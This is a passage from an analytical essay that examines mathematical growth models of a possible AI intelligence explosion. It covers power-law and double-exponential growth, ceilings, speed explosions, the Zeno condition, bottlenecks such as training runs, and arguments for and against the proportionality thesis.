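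With a constant number of researchers, percentage growth falls because the exponent on A, 1 − β, is below 1. Jones explained the steady growth of technology by a steadily growing number of researchers. The percentage growth rate of A is q · L^λ · A^(−β), which stays constant only if β times the growth rate of A equals λ times the growth rate of L. Technology then grows r = λ/β times as fast as the number of researchers, where r is the returns to research effort. With λ at 0.6 and β at 0.4, r is 1.5, so a research workforce that grows by 4% a year sustains technological growth of 6% a year.

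Now suppose that AI systems do all the research. Their labour is the amount of computing hardware, C, times software quality, so L = C · A. Substituting this into Jones's equation gives

dA/dt = q · C^λ · A^(1+λ−β).

This is the power-law equation again, with p equal to 1 + λ − β. Growth accelerates if λ is greater than β, meaning r is above 1, because the workforce now grows as fast as the technology. If r is 1.5, a workforce growing by 10% a year can sustain technological growth of 15%. The workforce then grows by 15% too, which can sustain still faster growth. If r is 0.5, a workforce growing by 10% can sustain technological growth of only 5%, so growth slows.

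More hardware speeds up progress without changing p. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, used a rather different equation and likewise found that extra computing, money or effort can speed up progress without affecting whether improvements amplify themselves.

The value of r determines whether growth accelerates but not how sharply. If λ and β are 0.6 and 0.4, r is 1.5 and p is 1.2. If they are 0.3 and 0.2, r is still 1.5 but p is only 1.1. If growth starts at 50% a year, the first combination reaches infinity after 10 years and the second after 20.

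The derivation depends heavily on labour rising in proportion to A. Chan and colleagues explain that this follows directly if A measures how cheaply AI systems run, because halving the cost lets the same budget run twice as many. If A measures how efficiently developers can train systems, a higher A means better researchers, not more of them. They then have to assume that the effective number of researchers rises in proportion to A, which they call potentially questionable.

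Cunningham and colleagues give a more general condition for accelerating growth, which splits the feedback into two parts. The first is the direct effect of existing technology on further discovery, which is 1 − β in Jones's model. The second works through AI systems, since better algorithms make them more capable and more capable systems find more algorithms. Its strength is the product of the elasticities of those two links. Growth accelerates if the two parts add up to more than 1. With λ at 0.6 and β at 0.4, each part is 0.6 if a 1% gain in algorithms raises capabilities by 1%, and the sum is 1.2. But if the same gain raised capabilities by only 0.5%, the second part would be 0.3 and the sum 0.9, so growth would slow even though λ is still greater than β.

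The symbol r means different things in different papers, so anyone comparing their figures has to check the definition. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, r is the exponent p, while Chan and colleagues use it for λ/β. The two are easy to confuse because both have a threshold at 1, but when λ is 0.6 and β is 0.4, p is 1.2 and λ/β is 1.5. Burtsev uses r for the baseline pace of research, which has no threshold, and β for how sharply progress slows near a ceiling.

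### Earlier models

Computer scientists had written equations with this kind of feedback long before economists applied Jones's model to AI. In *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, the roboticist Moravec (1999) assumed that each equal addition to the world's knowledge, W, multiplies computer speed, V, by the same factor, so that V = exp(W). If a constant number of people add to knowledge at a steady pace, computer speed grows exponentially, as it did under Moore's law. Moravec then supposed that computers do all the work, so that W grows at a rate proportional to V. V then follows the power-law equation with p equal to 2 and becomes infinite at a fixed date.

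Sandberg (2009), in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, reviewed models ranging from conceptual sketches to equations fitted to data. He found that even small increasing returns tend to produce radical growth. Economists often regard such growth as a defect in a model, but *models of singularity extended abstract* (2011) points out that finite-time singularities are typical wherever knowledge production has economies of scale, and that one could take this as a prediction about the real world. However, the same equations also imply infinite output, so they must fail at some point, and they don't show where.

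Sandberg also noted that few of the models described an intelligence explosion as such, and Ord makes a similar complaint about recent models of AI efficiency.

### Faster than any exponential, but never infinite

In the power-law equation, any growth that eventually outruns every exponential also reaches infinity by a fixed date, because both happen exactly when p is above 1. Ord shows that this is a peculiarity of powers of A. He considers the general equation

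dA/dt = f(A),

where f can be any function that stays positive. Growth outruns every exponential if f(A)/A, the percentage growth rate, rises without limit as A rises. A singularity requires more than this. Since A rises at the rate f(A), a small gain dA takes a time of dA/f(A). Adding up these times from the starting level to infinity gives the integral of 1/f(A). If the integral is finite, A reaches infinity by that time. If it is infinite, A never does.

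For 0.5 · A^1.5, starting from 1, the integral is 4, which matches the table. For 0.5 · A, the integral up to a level A is 2 ln A, which grows without bound as A increases, so exponential growth has no singularity.

Ord's main example lies between these two. If f(A) is A · log A, the percentage growth rate is log A, which rises without limit, so A grows faster than any exponential. But the integral of 1/(A · log A) is log(log A), which also rises without limit, so A never becomes infinite. It grows as a double exponential, an exponential whose exponent itself grows exponentially.

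To compare this with the earlier cases, let f(A) be 0.5 · A · (1 + ln A). This is the same function with the unit of A changed, so that growth again starts from 1 at 50% a year. After three years A is 32, twice the level of the curve with p at 1.5. The p = 1.5 curve overtakes the double exponential at about year 3.75 and becomes infinite at year 4. The double exponential is then only at about 600. A year later it is at about 72,000, and it keeps growing for as long as the equation holds.

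Only a narrow range of functions behaves like this, since raising log A to any power above 1 brings the singularity back. Still, Ord thinks that A · log A could arise naturally. It would if A were the number of AI researchers and each one's contribution rose with log A because researchers benefit a little from one another's work. The futurist Ray Kurzweil had earlier preferred this equation to those with p above 1, because he found it hard to see how a finite world could produce infinite knowledge. Ord also argues that such growth becomes the normal case if each round of improvement takes some minimum time.

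A forecaster therefore cannot infer a singularity from rising growth rates. If an AI system's ability grew by 10% one month, 20% the next, 30% the month after that, and so on, it would eventually exceed any exponential but still be finite at every date.

### Why one model has a ceiling and the other does not

Diminishing returns always lead to a ceiling in the generational model D(x) = c · x^e, but never in the power-law equation. This is because the exponent helps determine the next generation's level of intelligence in the generational model, but the rate of growth in the power-law equation.

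This is easiest to see if growth in both models comes in steps. Under the first rule, a designer at intelligence x builds a machine at 1.5 · √x. Under the second, the designer builds a machine at x + 0.5 · √x, which is a stepwise version of the power-law equation with p at 0.5. Both rules contain a square root, and under both, humans at 1 build a first machine at 1.5.

| Generation | 1.5 · √x | x + 0.5 · √x |
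|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 1.84 | 2.11 |
| 3 | 2.03 | 2.84 |
| 4 | 2.14 | 3.68 |
| 10 | 2.25 | 11.2 |
| 38 | 2.25 | 104 |

Under the first rule, the square root determines the whole level of the next machine, so the gain is 1.5 · √x − x. Because x grows faster than its square root, the gain reaches zero at 2.25, which is the ceiling. Under the second rule, the square root determines only what the designer adds to the existing level, so the gain is always positive and, in this case, grows.

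The "intelligence fizzle" scenario in Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) depends on the same choice. In this scenario, which describes a position Yudkowsky does not hold, an AI that invests an amount of work w in improving itself gets a return of only log(w). Reinvesting this return brings log(w + log(w)), and the sequence soon converges. If w is 1,000, the first return is 6.908 (using natural logarithms) and later returns settle at about 6.915. Logarithmic returns alone do not produce this fizzle, which also depends on each return replacing the last one. If the AI instead added every return to its stock of work, it would gain at least 6.9 in every round and double the stock after about 140 rounds, with no limit to further growth.

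The assumption that a stock doesn't shrink is natural for algorithms, since a laboratory keeps its old methods when new ones become harder to find. It is less obvious for the intelligence of a newly designed system, because a designer may not be able to build a system as intelligent as itself.

In the stepwise power law, p also determines which forms of the proportionality thesis hold, if we suppose that A measures intelligence and that all steps take equally long. Then D(x) = x + k · x^p. A designer's best machine surpasses the designer by k · x^p, which never shrinks as x grows if p is at least 0, so the difference form of the thesis corresponds to growth that is at least linear. The ratio D(x)/x is 1 + k · x^(p−1), which never falls if p is at least 1, so the ratio form corresponds to growth that is at least exponential. If p is between 0 and 1, the ratio form is false, but the machines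 still pass every finite level.

In models of automated research, the condition that r is at least 1 is thus the closest counterpart to the ratio form. Unlike the thesis, though, it is about the amount of research labour rather than intelligence.

### Adding a ceiling to the growth equation

A small change to the growth equation is enough to create a ceiling. The best-known example is the logistic equation,

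dA/dt = kA − kA²/K.

While A is far below K, the subtracted term is tiny and growth is almost exponential. As A approaches K, the two terms cancel out and growth stops. Ord generalises this by subtracting from f(A) any damping term that starts near zero and eventually catches up with f(A). The ceiling is the level of A at which the two are equal. Any possible limit on an AI's intelligence, such as a shortage of training data, could cause the damping.

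Explosive growth can end in the same way. Suppose that A would grow with p at 1.5, but that a factor of 1 − A/1,000 reduces the rate:

dA/dt = 0.5 · A^1.5 · (1 − A/1,000).

After three years A is 15.6, compared with 16 without the damping. At year four, when the undamped curve becomes infinite, A is about 700. Three months later it is about 990, and it never passes 1,000. The damping removes the singularity, but A still rises more than sixtyfold in the fifteen months after year three.

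Other limits can slow growth without creating a ceiling. Ord notes that a maximum percentage growth rate would turn an explosion into exponential growth, while a maximum on dA/dt would turn it into linear growth.

Burtsev's model limits capability, x, to a maximum of X and multiplies the rate of progress by (1 − x/X)^β, which slows it as x approaches X. He then divides the boost that a small improvement gives to later research by the extra difficulty it creates. Improvements amplify themselves while this ratio is above 1. If the boost stays finite, the ratio must fall below 1 before x reaches X, because the difficulty grows without bound near X. Amplification can therefore begin at one level of capability and end at another.

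Burtsev ran the model with different strengths of feedback, placing human-level AI halfway to the limit and superintelligence at 80% of it. Without feedback, human-level AI takes 24 years and superintelligence another 72. Feedback too weak ever to amplify itself brings superintelligence forward by 22 years. With moderate feedback, the ratio rises a little above 1 and falls back well before AI reaches the human level, but the two stages shorten to about 13 and 12 years. With the strongest feedback, they take 4.5 years and less than six months. All the runs approach the same limit, though Burtsev adds that a new type of AI could raise it and start another period of amplification. He chose the feedback strengths to illustrate the possibilities, because nobody has measured them directly.

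### What a finite record can show

Three of the curves above start at 1, grow at 50% a year at first, and then accelerate. After three years, the curve that will become infinite is at 16, the one that will level off at 1,000 is at 15.6, and the one that will grow forever without becoming infinite is at 32. Realistic measurements of AI progress are far too rough to tell the first two apart, and the highest curve at this point is not the one heading for a singularity.

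Better measurements could not settle whether a singularity is coming, because they would still cover only a limited range of A, and the integral test depends on f(A) at every level up to infinity. Ord still counts a measured elasticity above 1 as some evidence for an explosion and one below 1 as some evidence against it. He would also look at whether the elasticity is rising or falling.

Chan and colleagues warn that economists have tested these equations mainly on growth of a few per cent a year, far slower than growth in an intelligence explosion. They also accept that r must eventually fall below 1, since AI progress will run into computational and physical limits. A forecast therefore depends less on the value of r today than on how far A can rise before r drops below 1. Cunningham and colleagues expect the elasticities to change as bottlenecks appear, but they think even a temporary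 period of self-sustaining acceleration would be notable. In the example with a ceiling of 1,000, p effectively falls below 1 when A reaches about 330, after most of the explosion has happened.

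## The argument from ever-faster researchers

An older argument for runaway progress depends only on the researchers' speed. Suppose AI systems as able as human researchers design the processors they run on. Each new processor makes the researchers faster, so the next one arrives sooner. Chalmers calls this a speed explosion. It does not require any machine to be more intelligent than its designer.

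Yudkowsky gave a compact version in *Staring at the Singularity*, a 1996 essay that Chalmers quotes. He assumed that computing speed doubles after every two *subjective* years of work, meaning two years as the researchers experience them. The first doubling takes two calendar years. The researchers then think twice as fast and get through their next two subjective years in one calendar year. Later doublings take six months, three months, a month and a half and so on, and the total approaches four years:

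2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 4.

Infinitely many doublings therefore fit into four years, and computing speed passes every finite level before the four years end. The doublings soon become absurdly short. The tenth takes about a day and a half, and the thirtieth about a tenth of a second, in which the researchers would have to design, make and install a new processor. Yudkowsky later marked the essay as obsolete. Chalmers notes that Yudkowsky's later work does not endorse the essay's reasoning from hardware trends or its forecast of a singularity by 2021.

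### Solomonoff's growing workforce

The AI researcher Ray Solomonoff had published a similar argument eleven years earlier, though his equations describe more researchers, not faster ones. Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, imagined adding machines to the community of human computer scientists:

dc/dt = R · x

d(ln x)/dt = A · c

Here c is the size of the whole community and x is the computing power a dollar buys. Both start at 1. R is the yearly spending on machine researchers, scaled so that an R of 1 buys, at the starting prices, as much research capacity as all the human computer scientists have. The second equation makes the percentage growth rate of x proportional to c. Solomonoff chose the constant A so that a community of the original size doubles x every four years, and one twice as large doubles it every two.

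For any positive R, c becomes infinite at some date. Solomonoff calculated that this takes about 4.6 years if R is 1, 11 years if R is 0.1 and 21.5 years if R is 0.01, so spending a hundred times less makes the wait less than five times as long. He took the infinity to mean that the equations stop being valid as that date approaches. Even so, he thought it very likely that the community could grow at least a hundredfold within the 11 years. He considered the critical assumption to be that computing would keep getting exponentially cheaper, which had so far depended on radically new technologies such as the transistor and the integrated circuit.

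### How much work the next doubling takes

Both versions assume that every doubling of computing power takes the same amount of research. Suppose instead that each doubling takes g times as much research as the one before. The researchers are twice as fast each time, so each doubling takes g/2 times as long as the one before.

| g | First five doublings, in years | Long-run course |
|---|---|---|
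| 1 | 2, 1, 0.5, 0.25, 0.13 | Infinite speed at 4 years |
| 1.5 | 2, 1.5, 1.13, 0.84, 0.63 | Infinite speed at 8 years |
| 1.9 | 2, 1.9, 1.81, 1.71, 1.63 | Infinite speed at 40 years |
| 2 | 2, 2, 2, 2, 2 | Steady doubling every 2 years |
| 3 | 2, 3, 4.5, 6.75, 10.1 | Ever-slower doublings |

If g is below 2, the limit comes after 4/(2 − g) years. If g is 3, speed still has no ceiling, but the first ten doublings take about 227 years.

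The speed explosion therefore also depends on a proportionality assumption. Suppose each doubling of the researchers' speed multiplies the work needed for the next doubling by a factor g. Progress keeps its pace only if g is at most 2, and it accelerates only if g is below 2. In the power-law equation, the growth exponent p is 2 − log₂ g, so p is above 1 exactly when g is below 2. Moravec (2003), in *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, recalled being surprised that an exponent of only 2, which corresponds to Yudkowsky's case, produced a singularity.

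The regular doublings of the past are not enough to determine g, because the number of people working on chips was also changing. If the workforce grew by 50% from one doubling to the next, and nobody duplicated anyone else's work, each doubling took 50% more work than the last and g was 1.5. If the workforce doubled each time, g was 2, and ever-faster researchers would only have maintained the old pace. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* notes that Moore's law has required increasing amounts of labour and capital. The increase in labour suggests that g is above 1.

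*Re* (Hanson, 1999) quotes a message in which the programmer Hal Finney objected to Moravec's equations on similar grounds. Finney had recently presented similar mathematics himself, but he doubted that knowledge would keep growing in proportion to total computing power. He expected diminishing returns, as well as losses from coordinating ever more computers and people.

The speed explosion also requires researchers who are themselves programs, so that a faster processor speeds up all of their thinking. Better tools speed up only the work that people hand over to them. Chip designers have long used fast computers to design faster ones, and no speed explosion followed. *Sustained Strong Recursion* describes a thought experiment in which Intel's engineers in 2008 are either limited to computers from 1998 or given computers from 2018 in sealed boxes that reveal nothing about later technology.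 The essay tentatively concludes that, with the 1998 computers, progress would have stayed well above its 1998 rate.

### Speed without intelligence, and intelligence without speed

Chalmers holds that speed explosions and intelligence explosions are logically independent. Machines could keep getting faster without becoming more intelligent, and each machine could be 10% more intelligent than its designer even if every generation took ten years.

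He adds that gains in speed and intelligence work particularly well together. Suppose a greater-than-human machine can produce another that is twice as fast and 10% more intelligent in two subjective years, and that its successors can all do the same. Speed and intelligence then both pass every finite level within four calendar years. Without the gain in speed, the 49 generations needed to reach 100 times the human level would take 98 years.

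In this example, the doubling of speed determines the date, which would still be four years away if intelligence rose by only 1% per generation. The steady percentage gain, which the proportionality thesis is supposed to guarantee, keeps intelligence from levelling off. If the gains instead ran 10%, 5%, 2.5% and so on, intelligence would approach a ceiling, and greater speed would shorten the time this took without raising the ceiling.

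Chalmers accepted that the laws of physics prevent speed and intelligence from increasing forever. But he thought human processing was unlikely to be close to the physical limits, so both might still go far beyond the human level in a fairly short time.

Chalmers argued that even if the best possible algorithms are hardly better than ours, a being could still far surpass us by repeating the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, in one second. He put the project's length at five years, or about 158 million seconds, so an equally large team of equally able machines would have to think about 158 million times as fast as people. Reaching that speed takes 28 doublings, or 56 years at one doubling every two years. Chalmers added that the being would surpass us even further if hundreds of greater-than-human machines replaced the project's human geniuses.

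The example fits the project's theoretical work better than the project as a whole, because its members also had to build reactors, enrich uranium and test a bomb. Much of that would have taken just as long however fast they thought.

It is also hard to separate speed from intelligence in a being of this kind, and Hutter doubted that anyone can draw the boundary cleanly. A chess program on a faster computer can look further ahead before its time runs out, so it plays better moves, which its opponent sees as greater skill. But a better algorithm may produce the same answers as the old one in half as many steps, so that the only visible gain is in speed. Chalmers agreed that the boundary is not easy to draw, but suggested that we can distinguish speed improvements from algorithmic ones reasonably well and then stipulate which of them count as increases in intelligence.

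Whether speed counts as intelligence affects what the proportionality thesis claims. If it does, a speed explosion is one kind of intelligence explosion, and better chips alone could make the thesis true for a time. Chalmers assumed in 2010 that it does not, in which case a defender has to show that the designs themselves keep improving. Either way, speed does not make up for a missing ability, so a mouse that thought a million times faster would still be unable to design a processor.

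### Fitting infinitely many generations into a finite time

A finite number of finite gains can never add up to infinity, so a singularity requires infinitely many generations before some date. Whether they fit depends on the generation time, the calendar time that one generation takes. Let Tₙ be the generation time of the nth generation and ΔAₙ the amount it adds to the machines' capability A. Ord proves that A has a finite-time singularity if and only if both of these conditions hold:

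1. T₁ + T₂ + T₃ + … adds up to a finite total.
2. ΔA₁ + ΔA₂ + ΔA₃ + … grows without limit.

The proof is short. If the times add up to infinity, only finitely many generations finish before any given date, so A is still finite then. If the gains add up to a finite total, A has a ceiling. If the times add up to a finite total and the gains add up to infinity, all the generations finish by a fixed date and together raise A above every finite level. Ord calls the requirement that the times have a finite total the Zeno condition, after the Greek philosopher whose paradoxes involve completing infinitely many steps in a finite time.

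Meeting one condition, even by a wide margin, does not make up for failing the other. In one of Ord's examples, the generation times are 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, and each generation multiplies A by 2^A. The gains are enormous, but the times add up to infinity, so there is no singularity. In another example, the nth generation time is slightly shorter, at 1/n^1.01, and the nth generation adds only 1/n to A. If the first generation takes a year, the times now add up to about 100.6 years, and A becomes infinite at that point.

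Doubling times that shrink towards zero therefore don't prove that A will become infinite at some date. Suppose that every generation takes a year, and that successive generations multiply A by 2, 4, 16 and 256. The average doubling time within each generation falls from 12 months to 6, 3 and 1.5 months, and keeps falling towards zero. But A is finite at every date, because only one generation finishes each year. Ord also finds that in a continuous equation where improvements take effect after a fixed delay, growth can be faster than any exponential but cannot reach infinity.

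Moravec had already worked out how quickly the generations must shorten for their total time to stay finite. Suppose each generation takes the same amount of subjective work, and the first takes two calendar years. If the nth generation of machines is n² times as fast as the first, the total is 2 × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …), or about 3.3 years. If it is only n times as fast, the total is 2 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …), which grows without limit, though slowly: ten generations take 5.9 years and a thousand take 15. According to Ord, Moravec first noticed that a quadratic speed-up is enough and a linear one is not, and later located the boundary between them at a speed-up of n · log n · log(log n) and so on.

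If we apply the proportionality thesis to speed, its ratio form is enough for a speed explosion, but its difference form is not. Speeds of 1, 2, 3, 4 and so on satisfy the difference form, because each generation adds the same amount, but they produce no singularity. The ratio form produces one because it guarantees at least a fixed percentage gain per generation. The argument doesn't require that guarantee, however. With speeds of 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on, the percentage gains shrink towards zero, but all the generations still fit into 3.3 years.

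### Steps that do not speed up

In the example so far, every part of the design cycle has sped up along with the researchers. Now suppose that 2.4 months of the original 24-month cycle are a fixed step, such as waiting for a factory, and the other 21.6 months are work that takes half as long each time computing speed doubles.

| Doubling | Everything speeds up (months) | 2.4 months are fixed (months) |
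|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24 | 24 |
| 2 | 12 | 13.2 |
| 3 | 6 | 7.8 |
| 4 | 3 | 5.1 |
| 5 | 1.5 | 3.75 |
| 6 | 0.75 | 3.1 |
| 8 | 0.19 | 2.6 |
| 10 | 0.05 | 2.4 |

The generation times no longer add up to a finite total, so there is no singularity. At four years, when the original series reaches infinity, the machines are eight times as fast as at the start. Growth after that is still extremely fast. Doublings settle near one every 2.4 months, or five a year, which multiplies speed by 32 each year. The machines complete their 32nd doubling in just under ten years and are then about four billion times as fast as the first.

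This cycle can become at most ten times shorter, however fast the researchers are. Ord warns that even a steady tenfold speed-up would be dangerous, because each year would bring a decade of ordinary progress.

The singularity returns if the researchers can also keep shortening the slow step, even gradually. If its duration falls by 10% in each cycle, the slow steps add up to 24 months and the rest of the work to 43.2 months, so speed becomes infinite after 5.6 years. But if the slow step takes 2.4 months in the first cycle, half of that in the second, a third of that in the third and so on, there is no singularity, even though the step eventually takes less than a second.

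Ord thinks it highly unlikely that generation times can get arbitrarily close to zero, and expects each kind of improvement to have some minimum generation time. He thinks progress could plausibly start out exponential, at a rate that human researchers set. As AI took over more of the work, generation times would fall towards machine speeds and the growth rate would rise. Once generation times reached their minimum, growth would be exponential again, though much faster, until AI capability approached a ceiling. Only the period of falling generation times would look like the approach to a singularity.

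### Which steps are slow today

The original argument relies on new processors, and manufacturing them is the hardest step to speed up. A researcher who thinks a thousand times faster can finish a chip design sooner, but producing the chip in a factory still takes time. Chan and colleagues say hardware improvements typically depend on manufacturing and construction cycles that last years. Ord mentions decades for a successor to extreme-ultraviolet lithography, a technique for printing very fine patterns on chips.

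Recent arguments therefore focus on software, where a laboratory can use an improved AI system for further research almost immediately. The longest wait is usually for a training run, in which a computer fits a new model to its data. This can now take three months or more, and Chan and colleagues write that training runs appear to be the most significant of the slow steps.

Unlike a factory, a training run consists of computation, so the same run would take half as long on chips that were twice as fast, or with a training method that was twice as efficient. Ord describes a proposal by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson in which AI systems repeatedly shorten the training of their successors. If the gains in speed stayed above Moravec's threshold forever, a singularity would follow. Ord notes that Eth and Davidson do not claim such gains could continue indefinitely, and he expects training time to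 reach some minimum. But runs will not become shorter if developers use every gain in efficiency to train a larger model in the same three months.

Laboratories can also avoid some of the waiting. Chan and colleagues mention repeatedly improving one model after its main training run, though they say it is unclear how far this can go. Ord points out that an AI system can take only seconds to redesign its scaffold, the software that lets a model use tools and work through a task. But he expects these changes to stop producing improvements soon if the model itself stays the same.

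Experiments vary much more in length. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested ran hundreds of small ones within six days, but small experiments may reveal little about what works in the largest models. If researchers have to run larger experiments as models grow, this part of the cycle may not get shorter. Chan and colleagues found no direct evidence of how far slow steps hold back AI progress, and they want governments to consider requiring companies to report such evidence. Ord similarly suggests that leading laboratories might have to report their generation times, especially for training.

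If every generation needs a three-month training run, there can be at most four generations a year. For AI to advance as much in one year as it now does in ten, each generation would have to bring two and a half years' worth of today's progress. That may be possible, because researchers who think a thousand times faster than humans would have 250 subjective years to think during each run. But that time would be useful only if it led to better designs, and the researchers might spend most of it waiting for results.

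Once generation times reach a minimum, further acceleration has to come from larger gains per generation. As in the earlier model with steps of equal length, the difference form of the thesis then guarantees only linear growth, and the ratio form only exponential growth. Growth faster than exponential would require a design elasticity above 1.

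## Reasons for and against the thesis

The proportionality thesis has had little direct defence. Chalmers gave it a few sentences in 2010, and claimed only "some plausibility" for it on an intuitive measure of intelligence. Most of the other evidence for and against it comes from processes that resemble the design of intelligent machines, such as drug research, chip-making and the evolution of the human brain.

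### Turing and the average person

Chalmers expected a 10% gain in intelligence-related capacities to lead to breakthroughs, and so to a gain of well over 10% in the next generation. His evidence was a comparison between people. Alan Turing was only somewhat better at design than an average human, he suggested, but Turing designed a computer and the average human designs "nothing of importance". As an argument, this has three premises and a conclusion:

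1. Turing's design ability was only slightly greater than an average person's.
2. What Turing designed was vastly better than anything an average person would design.
3. What is true of these two designers is also true of designers more intelligent than any human.
4. Therefore, small gains in a designer's ability will keep producing large gains in its designs.

Thorstad objects that the Turing example confuses intelligence with design ability. Many of Turing's contemporaries were more intelligent than he was, yet much less able to design intelligent systems. Chalmers can reply that his argument works for any self-amplifying capacity, including design ability itself. But then we also have to score the machines on design ability, and it isn't obvious that Turing's machines had any. Thorstad also doubts the first premise, since Turing's achievements suggest that he was far better at design than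 the average person, not slightly better. If people's designs are the only evidence of their design ability, the example cannot show that a small difference in design ability produced a large difference in what people designed.

Even with intelligence as the measure, the example does not fit either form of the thesis. Suppose the average person scores 100, Turing 150, an early computer 1, and the average person's best design 0. Turing is 50 points ahead of the average person, but his design is only 1 point ahead of the average person's, so the difference form fails. The ratio form would require dividing by zero. If the average person's best design scores slightly above zero, the ratio between the two designs is enormous, but its size depends entirely on how close to zero that score is. Comparing a designer who can build something with one who can build almost nothing will always give a result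 like this.

Turing also had mathematical training and colleagues that most people lacked, whereas the design function holds such advantages fixed. A fairer test would compare designers who have the same tools and knowledge and can all build working systems of the same kind.

The third premise extends a pattern seen among humans to machines far more intelligent than they are. Thorstad calls the evidence local because it comes from a single point on a curve. He grants that the thesis may have held at some moments in the history of AI, and he would most expect it to have held in the early days of computing, before anyone had made the easy discoveries. He compares this with population growth. The world's population rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975, and a well-known model from 1960 implied that it would become infinite by 2026. But growth has since slowed, and in 2019 the United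 Nations projected that the population would level off at around 11 billion by 2100.

A defender needs the thesis to hold only up to about 100 times the human level. But both people in the example are at the very bottom of that range.

### Room above the human level, and ways to reach it

Chalmers also argued that humans are probably nowhere near an upper limit on intelligence. In his 2012 reply, he called the space of possible computations vast and said it would be extremely surprising if "the meanderings of evolution" had nearly exhausted it. The argument assumes that any limit comes from physics and the principles of computation, and that nothing drew evolution towards that limit in particular.

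Both assumptions are reasonable, and biology supports them. Yudkowsky notes that neurons fire at most about 200 times per second, that they send signals at less than a millionth of the speed of light, and that most people cannot multiply two three-digit numbers in their heads. Some of the pressures on the human brain are unrelated to the limits of thought. A larger head makes birth harder, and the brain already uses about a fifth of the body's energy.

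This argument makes it unlikely that the thesis fails because intelligence has an upper limit just above ours, but it gives no reason to expect proportionate gains as intelligence increases. With D(x) = 1.1 · √x, a series of machines, each designing the next, levels off at 1.21 times the human level even if a machine at 1,000 times that level is physically possible.

A line of designers could also get stuck at a *local maximum*, a design that is better than every similar design but worse than some very different ones. A search that proceeds only by small improvements, which computer scientists call "hill-climbing", stops at the first local maximum it reaches. Chalmers gave two reasons to expect AI design to get much further. Designs can vary in an enormous number of ways, so there are many possible ways to improve one. Designers can also use "hill-leaping", which means spotting a promising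 but quite different kind of design and going straight to it.

The first reason has some force. If a design can change in only two ways, both are fairly likely to make it worse. If it can change in a thousand independent ways, each as likely to help as to harm, some of them will almost certainly help. But once a design has been through many rounds of improvement, perhaps only one change in a thousand still helps, and later only one in a million. The design can then still be improved at every stage, but finding the next improvement takes more and more work. Chalmers considered these diminishing returns the more serious obstacle.

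Intelligent designers can leap straight to a finished design, without passing through useful intermediate stages. Yudkowsky gives the example of the freely rotating wheel, which evolution has produced only a handful of times because half a wheel is of little use to an animal. An engineer can imagine the whole wheel and build it.

But the thesis requires that a designer who is 10% more intelligent can see and reach designs that are at least 10% better, and the wheel example gives no evidence of how much better the designs would be. Thorstad similarly criticizes the philosopher Nick Bostrom's suggestion in *Superintelligence* (2014) that a single clever software insight might produce superintelligence. Thorstad accepts that this is possible but says Bostrom gives no evidence that it is likely. Chalmers claimed less than Bostrom. He allowed that some designs may be beyond the reach of both climbing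 and leaping, and concluded only that the two together can go far beyond ordinary human capacities.

### Ideas that become harder to find

Thorstad's main argument against sustained growth is that research is like fishing in a pond without putting the fish back. The first fish are near the surface and easy to catch, and the ones that remain are deeper and warier. Researchers make the easy discoveries first, so each further discovery takes more work. If AI design is like this, designers will have to keep getting better just to maintain their pace.

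He cites evidence from several fields. In the 1950s, American regulators approved over forty new drugs for every billion dollars of research spending, adjusted for inflation, but by the 2000s they approved less than one. Between 1971 and 1991, developed countries raised their spending on agricultural research by over 60%, but growth in crop yields fell by 15%, so growth per dollar fell by nearly half.

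The closest case to AI is Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip. *Are ideas getting harder to find?* (Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones and colleagues, 2020) compares the pace of progress in various fields with the research effort behind it. Thorstad reports its finding that the quality-adjusted research effort needed for one doubling rose eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014. Progress looked steady only because the industry kept adding labour and capital.

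At one doubling every two years, the eighteenfold rise was spread over about 21 doublings, so each took roughly 14% more research than the last. In the earlier model of ever-faster researchers, g is the factor by which the work grows from one doubling to the next. These figures put g at about 1.14, far below 2, the value at which progress stops accelerating. If the first doubling took two years, the researchers would reach infinite speed after about 4.7 years, compared with 4 years if ideas never became harder to find.

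Thorstad warns that even a small decline in productivity becomes very large when it compounds over many cycles. That is true, but the gains compound too. After 50 doublings at this rate, the next doubling would take about 830 times as much work as the first, but the researchers would be about a million billion times as fast.

This calculation favours the explosion in several ways. It assumes every part of chip-making speeds up with the researchers. The industry also increased its capital, which faster researchers would not supply. And future doublings may be much harder than past ones. Thorstad notes that the smallest transistors are only about ten times as wide as an atom, and that most forecasters think Moore's law has ended or will end this decade. The historical record therefore doesn't establish that chips could sustain an explosion, but the eighteenfold rise doesn't count against one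 either.

### Growth despite falling productivity

Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu made a more general version of this reply in 2023. They used economists' standard models of innovation, in which ideas become harder to find. Growth in these models still accelerates if AI can do most economically useful tasks and people can use the extra output to make more AI workers. The workforce then grows with output. Progress per researcher falls, but the number of researchers rises fast enough to more than make up for it.

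In the growth equations, research productivity falls whenever β is above zero, but fully automated research slows only if r, the returns to research effort, is below 1. Evidence that ideas are becoming harder to find is therefore not enough to show that this research would slow. That depends on how much harder they are becoming to find, compared with how fast the workforce grows.

Thorstad replies that he never presented falling productivity as decisive, and that it is one of five reasons for doubt in his paper. The others are that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence, that a single bottleneck can slow a whole process, that growth runs into physical limits, and that intelligence rises more slowly than computing power. He points out that several defenders of an intelligence explosion already include falling productivity in their models. He argues that, given all five reasons,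 defenders must give strong arguments for sustained growth, and that they have not done so. He also separates the singularity hypothesis, which is about intelligence, from weaker claims about the economy, which he considers contentious but worth taking seriously.

An economy could grow explosively by adding more AI workers of the same intelligence, so such growth would not test the thesis. But the answer also weakens his original argument, because if growth can accelerate while productivity falls, even many examples of falling productivity are weak evidence that growth will slow.

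Thorstad considers whether AI researchers might avoid the fall in research productivity. He agrees that they would cope better than humans with large amounts of existing knowledge, which is one cause of the fall. But he says the main cause is that the easier problems have already been solved, and replacing human researchers with AI would not change that. This is true, but a better researcher may solve the remaining, harder problems sooner, and the thesis is about how much difference the designer makes. Drug approvals and chip research provide little evidence about that, because the researchers were all human.

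### From computing power to performance

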